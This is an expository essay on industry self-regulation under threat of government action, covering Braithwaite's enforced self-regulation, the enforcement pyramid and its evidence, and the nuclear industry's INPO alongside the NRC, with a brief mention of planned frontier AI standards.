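# Enforced self-regulation and the government threat behind industry safety bodies

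## How industries regulate themselves and what a government threat adds

Self-regulation means that an industry, or a single firm, writes rules for its own conduct and enforces them on itself. The practice is common. Professional associations decide who may work as a lawyer or a dentist, advertisers run codes of conduct, and commodity exchanges discipline their own traders. Nuclear operators, stockbrokers and chemical companies have set up safety or conduct bodies, and in 2026 there were plans for a standards body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them.

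A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members. Governments rarely leave SROs entirely alone. A minister may have to approve the rules, or a legislature may warn that it will pass a law if the industry does not improve. A common view is that much of the good self-regulation does comes from this government involvement. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary measures work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them.

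The possible arrangements differ in two respects, according to Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the legal and economic literature. One is independence from government. The other is legal force, which runs from standards that firms may ignore, through rules whose breach leads to ostracism, to rules with penalties in law. Four arrangements matter here:

- In pure self-regulation, firms write and enforce the rules, and no official approves them or plans to replace them.
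- In self-regulation under threat, firms still write and enforce everything, but a legislature or agency may impose something worse if the results disappoint.
- A supervised SRO writes and enforces rules while a government agency watches over it and can overrule it. American stockbrokers work under such a body.
- In direct regulation, a government agency writes the rules, inspects the firms and punishes them itself.

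Terms vary by author. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl use "regulated self-regulation" for private rule-making within a legal framework and "co-regulation" for rules that officials and firms make jointly.

### Why governments leave rules to industry

The main reason for self-regulation is that firms know their own practices, and what improvements are feasible, better than a ministry does, so they can write workable standards at lower cost. Ogus adds that they can monitor each other more cheaply, that an informal body can amend its rules faster than a public agency can, and that the industry pays instead of the taxpayer. Self-regulation suits advertising because nobody can define acceptable advertising very precisely, and a regulator who treats every advertiser as an adversary is likely to get less cooperation.

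Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that the European Union's reform of its securities rules in the early 2000s handed the details to specialised committees because earlier rule-making had been slow and officials lacked the expertise. The committees could draw on people who worked in the markets. Delegation can also keep a policy steady when governments change.

Firms have their own reason to accept common rules. When customers cannot judge quality before they buy, one careless supplier damages the reputation of all the others, so the whole trade gains from enforcing a standard. Economic theory predicts that such schemes will last where a body can monitor its members cheaply, there are few local markets, and customers can easily switch suppliers.

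### How industry rules fail

This shared reputation also tempts firms to free-ride. Once customers trust the industry, any one firm can spend less on its own good conduct and still benefit from that trust.

In the nineteenth century, American railroads repeatedly tried and failed to limit competition among themselves through pools and mergers. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) explain in *Organizations, Regulation, and Economic Behavior* that private agreements of this kind break down because of free riding, weak enforcement and the arrival of new firms, especially where the firms are many, diverse and scattered. The railroads wanted to control prices rather than accidents, but a safety agreement among competitors has the same weakness if nobody can punish a member who breaks it.

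An SRO with power to fine or expel could supply the punishment, but it might not use that power against the members who fund it. In the studies of advertising and of commodity exchanges that Ogus surveys, the industry bodies became aggressive only when they saw a danger that public agencies would intervene.

A regulator or an SRO can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it oversees. The idea began as a criticism of government agencies. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The usual example was again the railroads. They had failed to restrain competition privately, so they sought federal regulation, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887, helped stabilise their profits.

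Capture is a more immediate worry with an SRO, since the firms already hold the rule-making power. An economist quoted by Ogus wrote that under self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset". There is decent evidence for this in the professions. Even after allowing for the cost of training, researchers found that lawyers, dentists and suppliers of eyeglasses earned more than they would have under competition. The results for architects and several medical professions were less clear.

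But capture is not inevitable. Much of the law on safety, pollution and civil rights does not fit Stigler's account, because outsiders pushed it on firms that did not want it. Schneiberg and Bartley describe a narrower version of the theory, in which capture is most likely when a few similar firms gain and a large, dispersed public bears the costs. A safety risk created by a few companies and spread thinly across everyone else roughly fits that description. The theory is therefore a reason to worry about the capture of government supervisors as well as private ones.

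### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use "hierarchy" for the state's power to impose decisions without the consent of those it governs. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the effect this power has on private negotiation and self-regulation even when the state does not use it. The phrase comes from the German scholars Fritz Scharpf and Renate Mayntz.

Scharpf (1991), in *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts* (the state's capacity to act at the end of the twentieth century), wrote about negotiations in which the government takes part. The government could impose a decision if it had to, but it would much rather have an agreement, either for political reasons or because it lacks information. The possibility of an imposed decision changes how the other parties bargain. Holding out no longer helps them, because it may only lead to a decree, and constructive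 proposals become more influential. Scharpf thought this held especially where the decree would be worse for everyone involved.

One of his examples is the Council of Ministers of the European Communities. When its rules changed to let a qualified majority decide, ministers still decided unanimously, but they reached agreement faster because a minority could now be outvoted.

Mayntz applied the idea to bodies that govern themselves, such as the German health system, where organisations of doctors and hospitals bargain over fees with the health insurance funds. In a 1998 essay included in *Über Governance* (2009), Mayntz argues that the state has changed how it controls such fields more than it has lost control of them. The state still ratifies agreements in law, can decide for itself when the parties fail to agree, and can intervene when the self-governing system falls short. On this account,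 self-regulation in the shadow of hierarchy can be more effective than either state command or self-regulation alone.

"Can be" is the right strength for the claim. Mayntz insists elsewhere in the collection that whether private rule-making serves the common interest is an empirical question. The evidence on government threats is mixed. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that a threat of legislation prompted the European paper and PVC industries to regulate themselves. Meyer's *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* gives a counterexample from intermodal transport, the movement of freight by more than one means of transport. Standard-setting there did not depend on a credible threat of government intervention.

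### What the threat is worth to a firm

A threat is credible if its targets expect the government to carry it out should they fail to comply. This expectation can be stronger or weaker, so some simple arithmetic helps. The reasoning follows economic models such as Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, where a background threat of legislation induces polluters to join a voluntary agreement.

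Suppose that a government rule would cost a firm 100, and that the industry's own programme would cost it 40. The programme is cheaper because the firm can choose its own methods. Suppose also that the programme is sure to prevent the rule. If the chance of the rule without the programme is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100 × *p*, and the programme pays whenever

100 × *p* > 40, that is, when *p* is above 40%.

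At a 60% chance, the firm expects to lose 60 by waiting, so it spends the 40, but at 30% it expects to lose only 30, so it waits.

The result depends on the assumption that the programme is sure to work. If the programme only cut the chance of the rule from 60% to 30%, and the firm could not recover its 40 when the rule came anyway, the firm's expected cost would be 40 + 30 = 70, more than the 60 it faces by doing nothing. Under these terms, a programme is worth having only if it lowers the chance of the rule by more than 40 percentage points.

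Suppose the firm is now one of twenty in its industry. The chance of the rule is zero if all twenty run the programme, and rises by three points with each firm that shirks, up to 60%. A single shirker saves 40 and adds only 3 to its own expected cost. Every firm therefore shirks, and each ends up with an expected cost of 60 when it could have had 40. An SRO can prevent this if it can impose a large enough penalty. Shirking gains a firm 37 here, so a fine of 38 would stop it if shirkers were certain to be fined.

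However, a voluntary scheme can work despite free riding. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) describes an industry of two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target, leaving each with 64. If both firms voluntarily cut to 8, each earns 96. If only one joins, it must cut to 6 and earns 84, still more than under the tax, while the other keeps emitting 10 and earns 100.

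Full cooperation does not hold, because either firm could raise its earnings from 96 to 100 by dropping out. Total failure does not hold either, because once one firm has dropped out, the other is better off doing all the work (84) than suffering the tax (64). The industry therefore meets the target with one firm paying and the other free riding. This is unfair and wasteful, since two firms cutting a little would spend less in total than one firm cutting a lot. It is also fragile. With a stricter target of 12 units, the lone participant earns 36, the same as under the tax, so an outcome in which neither firm joins also becomes possible.

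Unlike a firm in the industry of twenty, the last participant in Dawson and Segerson's model knows that its exit would bring the tax, because the regulator has announced a number and is certain to act on it. When a large industry faces only a vague threat, no single firm knows whether its own exit would lead the government to act.

Cooperation can also break down later if the threat of regulation weakens. Suppose the twenty firms do cooperate, but an election or a crowded legislative calendar then cuts the chance of a rule from 60% to 30%. The programme still costs 40, while dropping it now costs an expected 30. Every firm gains by doing less, including those that were never tempted to free-ride.

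A firm can reduce the threat of legislation by behaving well. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator that has a better chance of getting a law passed if it spends more effort. The benefit of the law is the gap between the best level of pollution control and the level the firm has already reached. As the firm does more on its own, this gap shrinks, so the regulator has less reason to fight for the law and the law is less likely to pass. A firm that understands this will act early to weaken the case for making it do more.

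Fleckinger and Glachant find that the firm's early effort leaves society better off if legislation is the regulator's only tool. If the regulator would otherwise have negotiated an agreement, the early effort leaves society worse off, because it weakens the threat that gives the regulator its bargaining power. Fleckinger and Glachant also assume that the firm keeps its promises. A firm able to break them could instead run the programme until the bill dies and then let it lapse.

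### What a backstop needs

A state backstop is a government body with the power, the information and the will to act if self-regulation fails. A government can easily have one of these without the others.

Legal power means the body can impose something firms want to avoid, such as a binding rule, a fine or the loss of a licence. Officials often rely on much less when they threaten firms. *Ruling by bullying*, a 2026 article on internet governance, describes threats ranging from verbal pressure to hearings, white papers and legislative inquiries. An agency that already has the power it needs is in a stronger position than a legislator who must first find a majority.

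A government has independent information when it can learn of a failure from someone other than the industry, such as its own inspectors or outsiders who raise the alarm. A government that delegates for lack of expertise may also lack the expertise to check the results, which would weaken its threat to step in. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesize that the more technically complex a field is, the less control a government will have over the body it delegates to.

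Willingness to act is the hardest of the three to observe in advance. Intervention takes money and political effort, so Ogus notes that a self-regulatory organisation may not find the threat credible. A very drastic penalty can make the threat less credible if no official would dare to use it. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite addressed this problem with the enforcement pyramid, in which responses escalate from persuasion to loss of licence. Willingness also changes with events. Schneiberg and Bartley observe that a nuclear accident or a public scandal can put companies on the defensive and give outsiders a new opening.

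Weakness in any one of the three weakens the whole threat. An agency with full legal power that discovered 70% of failures and acted on 70% of those would impose the rule 49% of the time, and the firm with the 40-point programme would find the programme worth its cost. If the agency discovered only half of the failures and was just as willing to act, the figure would drop to 35%, and the firm would do better to skip the programme and risk the rule.

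## Braithwaite's proposal and the enforcement pyramid

No government can pay for enough inspectors to check every factory, mine and set of accounts. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that companies do most of the checking themselves, under rules of their own that the criminal law would enforce. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives, many of them in the drug industry. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance.

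Company inspectors could also do things the law did not allow officials to do. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff were writing down "100%" whenever a drug sample tested weak, and slipped weak samples into the batch to see who would report them.

But a firm that can find its own violations may not want to stop them. Braithwaite thought that a voluntary programme would deal with violations that cost the company money and some that cost it nothing, but would usually ignore the profitable ones. He meant enforced self-regulation to keep the company's expertise while giving it a motive to stop violations it would otherwise ignore.

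### How the 1982 scheme would work

1. The government orders each company to write safety, environmental or accounting rules that fit its own operations.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. The legislature sets a minimum that every company's rules must meet. For coal mines, it might tell the agency to run the approvals so as to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.
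3. The company sets up and pays for an internal compliance group, which inspects the company's operations. Government inspectors mainly audit this group, looking at how independent it is and how many violators the company has disciplined. They also make some spot checks of their own.
4. If management refuses to correct a violation or to discipline the people responsible, the head of the compliance group must report the refusal to the agency. Failing to report it is a crime.
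5. A company that breaks its approved rules commits an offence, even though it wrote them.

Braithwaite's scheme depends mainly on the duty to report. In an ordinary company, an executive can overrule the safety staff and nobody outside will hear of it. Under the scheme, doing so would give prosecutors a case and a list of useful witnesses, so the executive would usually find it better to give in. Staff write less frankly when they expect an official to read their reports, so the group's routine reports would stay confidential unless the company rejected the group's advice.

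Accounting shows why Braithwaite wanted each firm to have its own rules. Many countries require company accounts to be "true and fair", a phrase so vague that an accused company can always find an eminent accountant to defend what it did. A detailed national rulebook would be easier to enforce, but no single one suits both a bank and a small manufacturer. If each company had to write its own detailed rules, a prosecutor would only need to show that the company had broken them.

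Under enforced self-regulation, unlike in a self-regulatory organization, each company answers to the government for its own rules. It gains nothing from its competitors' good conduct and does not depend on them for enforcement, so free riding mostly disappears.

Braithwaite still saw a use for industry bodies. Two competitors of the drug company Richardson-Merrell had tested its drug MER/29 and found it dangerous. They had no industry body to tell, so they warned only Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them. Braithwaite thought that where the possible harm is serious, a trade association's programme can usefully supplement government control but never replace it.

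### Precedents and admitted weaknesses

No country had the whole scheme in 1982, but several had parts of it. For example, airlines wrote their own procedures for the flight path, approach altitudes and survival equipment on a new route, and the national aviation authority had to approve them before the airline could fly it. In Australia, breaking these procedures could lead to prison.

American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs and controlling dust, which a federal agency approved. They could also ask to replace a federal safety standard with a method of their own that protected miners equally well, and the agency granted about 600 such requests between 1977 and the time of Braithwaite's article. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for not following the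 approved roof plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules of this kind.

Drug laboratories had the other half of the scheme, internal compliance checks. From 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the rules for safety testing and required each laboratory to run a quality assurance unit that checked compliance and reported to management. The companies argued that these units would stop being frank if the FDA read their findings, and the FDA agreed not to ask for the findings in routine inspections. Braithwaite's rule on confidentiality is a compromise between giving the regulator such findings and keeping them private.

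Braithwaite acknowledged that approving thousands of separate rulebooks might cost more than writing one. The mining agency's experience was fairly reassuring, since most plans took a couple of days of staff time, though an unusual one could take thirty. He also acknowledged that small firms could not support an independent compliance group, so government inspectors would still have to visit them.

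A more serious danger is that officials and companies would make cosy local deals, so Braithwaite would not let mines negotiate over coal dust. He wanted a national limit, and thought a mine that could not meet it should close. He also expected company lawyers to get loopholes past the agency, and admitted he had "no satisfactory answer" except that companies find loopholes in general laws too.

Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the compliance group's independence. Even if the group is formally independent, management can punish awkward staff with small budgets, bad offices and refused travel. Braithwaite replied that he had seen compliance groups in drug companies win many arguments against executives. In coal mines, designated miners inspected the workings before each shift and regularly recorded serious violations in a book that government inspectors read. This is decent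 evidence that insiders will report against their employer, but it doesn't show how much they leave out. Braithwaite accepted that the miners did not record everything they saw.

The agency can also fail to do its part. When an Air New Zealand plane with 257 people aboard crashed in Antarctica, Braithwaite partly blamed officials for not examining an unusual route closely enough.

### Tit-for-tat

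Ten years later, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Braithwaite and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres made enforced self-regulation one part of a larger theory. They wanted to settle an old argument between people who thought companies obeyed only when punished and people who thought persuasion worked better, so they asked when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade.

Their answer was tit-for-tat, in which the regulator begins by cooperating, punishes a firm that cheats, and cooperates again once the firm complies. They took the idea from John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated game in 1984. In his example of a factory that emits sulphur, the agency can be flexible about technical breaches or enforce every rule strictly, and the firm can make an honest effort to cut pollution or do as little as it can get away with.

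| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes an honest effort | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If they play only once, both follow these incentives and end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, though both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million.

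Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose the firm and the agency play once a year and the agency uses tit-for-tat. A firm that evades this year saves $1 million. Next year the agency is strict, so a firm that returns to honest effort pays $4 million instead of $2 million, and the agency then relents. The firm has gained $1 million and lost $2 million, so evasion is profitable only if the chance of meeting the agency again is below 50%. The same threshold applies to a firm that evades every year, since it saves $1 million once and then pays an extra $1 million in each later year.

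Tit-for-tat therefore suits industries where the same firms and officials deal with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a purely profit-seeking firm that the regulator deals with only once.

They also had a reason that does not depend on the game. Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes had convinced him that most managers care about both money and doing the right thing, and that either motive may guide their decisions on a given day. Some nursing homes made expensive improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Inspectors who begin with threats insult such people and teach them to resist, but never punishing anyone encourages others to cheat, which discourages the honest.

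Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if they believed that the 5% faced a real threat of punishment. If that is roughly right, punishing cheats is useful mainly because it affects firms that are willing to comply but do not want to be the only ones complying.

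### One violation on its way up

The enforcement pyramid turns tit-for-tat into a series of steps. Ayres and Braithwaite give a six-level example that they think could suit regulating workplace safety, the environment or nursing homes. The base is wide because most cases should end there.

Suppose a coal company's approved plan requires roof bolts every four feet, and an inspector finds a tunnel where they are six feet apart.

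- **Persuasion.** The inspector explains the danger and agrees a date for the repair.
- **Warning letter.** The date passes and the company has done nothing, so the agency writes to say what will follow.
- **Civil penalty.** The company still delays, and the agency fines it.
- **Criminal penalty.** The company pays the fine and leaves the roof alone. The agency prosecutes.
- **Suspension of the licence.** The mine closes until the company has bolted the roof.
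- **Revocation of the licence.** The company loses the mine for good.

If the company repairs the roof after the fine, the agency stops escalating and begins its next visit with advice, though it can still take the earlier violation into account. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a politician's maxim for this, "Forgive but never forget", from the political theorist Robert Goodin.

Few companies should get far up this ladder, because the manager knows from the first meeting where refusal leads. The severe sanction at the top is therefore supposed to make persuasion work at the base. The inspector can be friendly without seeming weak, and a manager who means to comply need never think about the licence. Escalation also discourages stalling. If an agency only negotiates, a firm gains by delaying, since it postpones the expense and may win concessions. That advantage can disappear when each month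 of delay brings a heavier penalty.

Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the severity of the one at the top. Some agencies have only one serious sanction, such as the power to take a television station off the air, and nobody expects them to use it for an ordinary breach. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid" and suggests that it may be worse than having no formal sanctions. The firm in the earlier example has a safety programme that costs 40. If its licence is worth 1,000 but it sees only a 1% chance of losing it over this breach, the expected penalty is 10, and the firm will skip the programme. A fine of 60 that the agency would impose four times out of five has an expected cost of 48, which is more than the cost of the programme, so the smaller penalty deters the firm.

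Ayres and Braithwaite had some evidence that agencies with strong powers tend to regulate gently. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had compared 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a commercial bank. Ayres and Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns", and admitted that the data could not show whether they achieved more than other agencies. An agency may leave its powers unused because everyone complies or because the industry it regulates has captured it.

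A regulator with little power can rely on its reputation, at least for a while. British courts imposed trivial fines for water pollution, so inspectors talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and let companies believe that prosecution was inevitable. Such a bluff works until a determined company tests it, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that it could last long in a country as litigious as the United States.

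### A pyramid for a whole industry

The second pyramid applies to a whole industry and bears more directly on industry safety bodies. At the base, the government agrees a goal with the industry and leaves it to reach that goal by self-regulation. If firms abuse that freedom, the government moves up to enforced self-regulation, as in the 1982 scheme. Above this is ordinary government regulation, in which officials choose when to punish. At the top, officials must punish every violation they find.

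Every step up the pyramid makes compliance easier to enforce and the rules more rigid and adversarial, so an industry usually has good reason to stay near the base. Ayres and Braithwaite expected this to change how trade associations behave. An association that fears a harsher regime has a reason to discipline the members whose conduct might bring it on, and it can use the threat of that regime to frighten them. The government can bluff an industry more easily than a single firm, because a new regime would be a heavy burden and its likelihood is hard to judge.

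However, bluffing an industry does not stop its members from free riding, so the industry pyramid works through an SRO only if the SRO can punish free riders.

### Public interest groups as a third party

Under tit-for-tat, officials and firms learn to cooperate when the same people meet year after year, but this repeated contact also creates the best conditions for capture and bribery. Governments often respond by rotating inspectors or cutting their discretion, which also makes cooperation harder.

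Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed tripartism, which brings in a public interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information that the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and be able to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. If an official went easy on a firm, the group could see this and take the firm to court itself.

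Workplace safety is their simplest example. An elected union representative goes round the factory with the government inspector, attends the closing meeting and receives the report. If the inspector fails to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative can pursue the matter. Most Australian states had recently passed similar reforms.

Firms can capture a public interest group too. As a safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, to be able to accuse the current representative of selling out and take over the seat. They also warn that legal rights are of little use to a group without money or technical advice, and suggest that the state provide both. Even so, a group would find it hard to monitor a highly technical industry. Miners can often see that a roof is bad, but in such an industry the company's own engineers may be the only people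 who understand a hazard.

Braithwaite writes on his website that tripartism is central to the theory, and argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation without some third party. Yet governments have copied the pyramid far more readily than tripartism. Scott thinks *Responsive Regulation* has had most influence through its lessons about the state's role, and that scholars and officials neglected the parts about business and civil society.

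### Why governments liked it, and what the tests found

In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) calls Ayres and Braithwaite's model arguably the most influential in regulatory enforcement in recent years, citing Peter Mascini among others. Its appeal is partly political. Ayres and Braithwaite were surprised at the range of ideologies among their supporters, and guessed that people who disagree about the aims of regulation can still agree on a fair way to negotiate. A business lobby can like the base of the pyramid while a consumer group likes the top.

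Legislatures can also write the model into law. Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, for example, provides for compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed fines below criminal prosecution. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Braithwaite (2015) list dozens of applications, including agencies for aviation, radiation and gene technology. They do not assess how well the applications worked, and they warn that it is hard to tell whether an agency has put the principles into practice or only endorsed them.

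There is less evidence of results than this popularity suggests. The most relevant review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. It used 80 effect sizes, or estimates of how much an intervention changed corporate offending, from 58 studies. It sorted the interventions into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations. Of the single interventions, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations had a consistent and significant effect on both companies and individuals.

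Schell-Busey and colleagues liken this result to responsive regulation, and Braithwaite's website cites it as evidence that the theory works. The result supports only part of the theory. The pyramid requires regulators to persuade first and then escalate, but an agency that inspected and fined everyone from the first day would also be combining treatments. Braithwaite (2016) responded in the same journal issue with *In Search of Donald Campbell*. He found the conclusions credible given the limited data, and agreed that researchers still had to work out how to combine punishment and persuasion.

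An earlier review by much the same team, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), is less encouraging about punishment. It summarised 106 studies and found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. According to CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department summary of that review, ten cross-sectional studies together showed no significant effect of punitive sanctions on offending by companies. This is a problem for the pyramid, which depends on firms fearing its upper levels. However, cross-sectional studies are a weak test because they compare firms at one point in time, and the firms punished most may well be the ones that offend most, which can hide a deterrent effect.

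Both reviews also have a problem with definitions. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, re-examined the team's own data and concluded that meta-analysis is problematic when researchers mean different things by a term such as "corporate crime". The research funder 3ie, which grades reviews, places high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which has the finding most favourable to responsive regulation.

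A direct test would have to check whether agencies actually escalate and whether firms notice. Nielsen and Parker, in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, point out that researchers have rarely tested the theory as a whole. One obstacle is that the theory has at least two versions. In one, the regulator responds in kind to each move by the firm. In another, the regulator relies on restorative justice, where the parties discuss how to repair the harm.

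There is good evidence that agencies use the lower levels of the pyramid. Grabosky and Braithwaite's survey of Australian agencies found that they relied largely on education, advice and persuasion, and kept formal sanctions for the worst and most persistent offenders. It is more doubtful whether firms see the rest of the pyramid. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) studied what businesses thought of Australia's competition and consumer regulator, whose chairman, Allan Fels, had used the media aggressively to publicise enforcement. The findings supported the theory, but only a minority of businesses saw the agency as responsive. An agency can follow the pyramid and still get little benefit if most firms believe it is always harsh or always soft.

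### Really responsive regulation

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, accept that the pyramid improved on relying wholly on punishment or wholly on persuasion, but object that it deals with too small a part of a regulator's job. They had studied enforcement for the British environment department in seven fields, including pesticides, waste dumping and fishing.

In fishing, for example, boats move over a huge area and land their catch at many places, so inspectors see only a small fraction of landings, and an official audit found the number of undetected violations "impossible to determine". The pyramid is a guide to handling violations that inspectors have already found. It gives them little help in finding more, and harsher penalties at the top don't increase the rate of discovery.

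Baldwin and Black also doubt that firms always respond to the regulator, because competition or the habits of the trade may matter far more to a firm. If an agency already knows that a group of firms ignores advice, it wastes time by starting with advice. It would do better to sort firms by type and start higher up the pyramid with the bad ones. Moving back down can also be difficult, because a prosecution damages the relationship that persuasion relies on.

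They want regulators to respond to five things besides a firm's compliance record: how the firm thinks and operates, the other institutions around it, the different ways regulatory tools work, the regulator's own results, and changes in any of these.

Ayres and Braithwaite had partly anticipated this. They wrote that the best strategy depends on context and history, and they described responsiveness as an attitude more than a set of instructions. They were wary of sorting firms in advance, because labeling a firm incorrigible may be a mistake and may cause the firm to become incorrigible. Their nursing home research suggested that even ruthless managers often had a cooperative side that a skilled inspector could bring out.

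That is a fair answer on sorting, but the more an agency adjusts its response to circumstances, the harder it is for a firm to predict what will follow a refusal, and the threat depends on that prediction. Really responsive regulation makes this problem worse. Baldwin and Black themselves consider whether it requires more analysis than a regulator with limited time and money can do.

Lawyers raise the related objection that two firms that commit the same violation may be treated differently because one was more cooperative, while the rule of law normally requires like cases to be treated alike. Scott answers that agencies should publish their enforcement policies and report what they do, so that firms know in advance how cooperation will count. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) notes in an overview of the research that frontline staff also need guidance and training,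 or their wider discretion can turn into favouritism. Britain wrote responsive principles into a code for regulators and a 2008 act. Some critics there complain that officials now use soft measures even where a violation deserves a harsh one.

### When the first mistake is a catastrophe

In the coal mine example, the roof could fall between the inspector's first and second visits. Baldwin and Black argue that when a risk could be catastrophic, escalating step by step may not be feasible, and the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid.

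The problem is inherent in tit-for-tat, which lets the firm cheat once and relies on the next round to correct it. Suppose that leaving a violation alone for a month carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident. If the accident would kill one person, the month of persuasion adds 0.001 expected deaths, and a regulator might accept this for the sake of better cooperation later. If it would kill 10,000 people, the same month adds 10 expected deaths, but the benefits of starting with persuasion do not grow in proportion.

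Ayres and Braithwaite don't reply to this directly in their chapter on the pyramid, but they discuss firms that neither conscience nor fear can move. They call such firms "loose cannons" that can do the greatest damage, and say that the law needs sanctions that disable a firm, such as taking away its licence, as well as sanctions that deter. They would also disable a firm whose offence is so profitable that no penalty could deter it. Even so, they would generally try persuasion first, because such firms are rare and hard to recognise in advance. This is sensible for nursing homes, where a regulator can usually recover from misjudging a home, but it is a poor argument where a single misjudgement could be a disaster.

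Under enforced self-regulation, as Braithwaite's 1982 article describes it, the agency approves a company's rules before it has to deal with any violation. An airline, for example, could not fly a new route until officials had accepted its procedures. Some limits, such as the one on coal dust, were not negotiable. A government could likewise require a licence and set fixed limits at the start for a catastrophic hazard, and keep the pyramid for lesser breaches. Approval protects people only when someone examines the plan properly, as the Antarctic crash showed.

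It also helps to separate stopping a danger from punishing the person who caused it. The mine inspector can close the tunnel on the first visit and still treat the manager as someone who made an honest mistake. This keeps much of what Ayres and Braithwaite valued in a gentle start, since managers resent being treated as criminals more than they resent having to make a repair. But the agency needs the legal power to stop work at once and inspectors who can recognise the danger before anything has gone wrong.

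## Nuclear power: INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

If regulators begin with gentle persuasion, they may act too late to prevent a reactor accident. Two bodies inspect every nuclear plant in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that the utilities fund and run. INPO is often cited as an example of successful self-regulation, so it matters how much of its success depends on the NRC.

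### How the utilities came to police each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main account of how the industry responded. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident, in an industry where each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Utilities learned from the accident that one careless company could ruin them all, which is what the book's title refers to.

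A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created INPO. They had reason to forestall a possible federal rule as well as to prevent another accident. The federal government had largely left management and training to the utilities, but a National Academies study notes that the NRC considered stricter regulation in the early 1980s, while the industry was organising its own effort.

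INPO had little authority at first. Wallace said in a 2011 presentation on INPO that some members challenged it during its first five years, and that the industry gave it more power after a review by senior executives.

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that by about 2010 INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of around 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up the inspection. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

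The borrowed inspectors knew reactors as well as the people they inspected did, and they took ideas back to their own plants. INPO could also match industry salaries, which a federal agency usually can't.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every November its president takes the chief executives of all the utilities, 26 of them in 2010, into a private room and reveals every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

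The public never sees the grades. INPO circulates the lessons from an inspection with the plant's name removed, but it meets the NRC four times a year and notifies the agency of serious problems at particular plants. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found about twelve occasions in two years when the NRC did not issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public learned less than it would have from NRC notices.

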